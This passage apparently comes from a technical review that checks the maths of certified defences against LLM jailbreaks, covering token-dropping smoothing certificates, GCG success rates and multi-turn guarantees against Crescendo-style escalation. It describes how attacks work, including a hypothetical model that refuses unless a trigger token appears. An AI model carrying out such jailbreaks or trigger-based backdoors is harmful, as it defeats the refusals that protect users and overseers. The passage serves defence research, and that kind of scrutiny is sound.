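As with deleted words, the result is safe if the original lead is greater than 2(1 − ρ). Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and the program that computes the certificates require only a lead greater than 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1. Since a lead can never exceed 1, this difference determines whether there is any certificate at all.

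The paper's preferred setting keeps 70% of the tokens. For one replaced token, ρ is 0.3, so the proof requires a lead of 1.4, which is impossible because even a unanimous vote gives a lead of 1. The printed theorem requires only 0.4. An example from the paper shows that the proof's requirement is the correct one. In it, a model refuses unless it sees one particular trigger token. Without the trigger, the vote for refusal is unanimous, so the printed theorem certifies it. If the attacker puts the trigger into the message, 70% of the copies contain it and the model complies with those, so replacing one token reverses the certified vote.

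The next table compares the median certificates Cheng and colleagues report with the most changes their proof could allow when the vote is unanimous. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median certificate | Most the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
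| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

A valid version of the method can therefore certify robustness to a few changes, but only for a model that sees too little of the prompt to make much use of it. Text classifiers that delete words have much the same limit.

Even the mistaken theorem cannot produce an average of 14.6, because with 100,000 copies, 99.9% confidence and 70% of the tokens kept, it allows at most seven changes for a unanimous vote. Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. For instance, Cheng and colleagues give SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2% in the text, but their table lists 4.2 as its average certified radius and 62.1% as its certified accuracy.

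The attack tests do not depend on the theorem. Cheng and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 84.2% of requests against the ordinary model and on 1.2% with their defence. Training on thinned prompts may well make a model harder to attack, but these figures are measurements, not guarantees. The errors elsewhere are a reason to wait until someone replicates them.

### Whole conversations

All these certificates cover a single prompt, but an attack can be spread over a conversation. One such attack, Crescendo, leads the model towards a harmful answer in small steps and has succeeded against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried to extend certification to multi-turn attacks in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*.

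If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever happened in earlier turns, then all k turns are safe with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, the guarantee stays above 90% for only two turns, and falls to 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. Liu and colleagues proved that no method can give a better guarantee in general, because the probability is exactly pᵏ when the turns are independent.

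One idea for getting a better bound is to sort the states of a conversation into clusters, on the assumption that most turns stay within a cluster and are safer than the worst case. In one example, 17 of 20 turns stay within a cluster and are each safe with probability 0.98, while three move between clusters and are each safe with probability 0.7. Multiplying these gives a 24% guarantee that the whole conversation is safe. That is double the 12% from using a worst case of 0.9 for every turn, but still too low for a developer to rely on.

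Their other idea, "safety persistence", is based on how far a conversation is from becoming unsafe. β is a lower limit on the probability that a turn is safe and also keeps a fixed share of that distance. They show that k turns are safe with a probability of at least βᵏ. This bound cannot improve on the simple one, pᵏ, if β and p both describe the worst case, as their definitions require, because every turn that meets both conditions is also safe and so β cannot be larger than p.

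Liu and colleagues derive conditions that would guarantee persistence, but acknowledge that these conditions give no useful bound in many practical settings. In their experiments, they therefore estimated the probabilities from 100 samples per cluster. If all 100 are safe, the true probability could still be as low as 97% at the usual 95% confidence, and 0.97²⁰ is only 54%. Random samples also cannot establish a worst case over every state a conversation might reach.

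The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models with three to seven billion parameters. The share of conversations that stayed safe under a Crescendo-style attack was 19 to 30 percentage points above the calculated lower bound. This result is consistent with a valid bound, but weak attacks could produce the same result even if the bound were wrong. The main safety test was a program that looked for refusals and listed unsafe terms.

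The formal guarantee assumes that each message differs from some reference message by a few character edits, five in the main experiments. Liu and colleagues state that it does not cover Crescendo's messages, which are new sentences whose effect comes from their meaning. Their framework could allow broader changes to each message, but only once someone has a single-turn certificate that covers changes in meaning.
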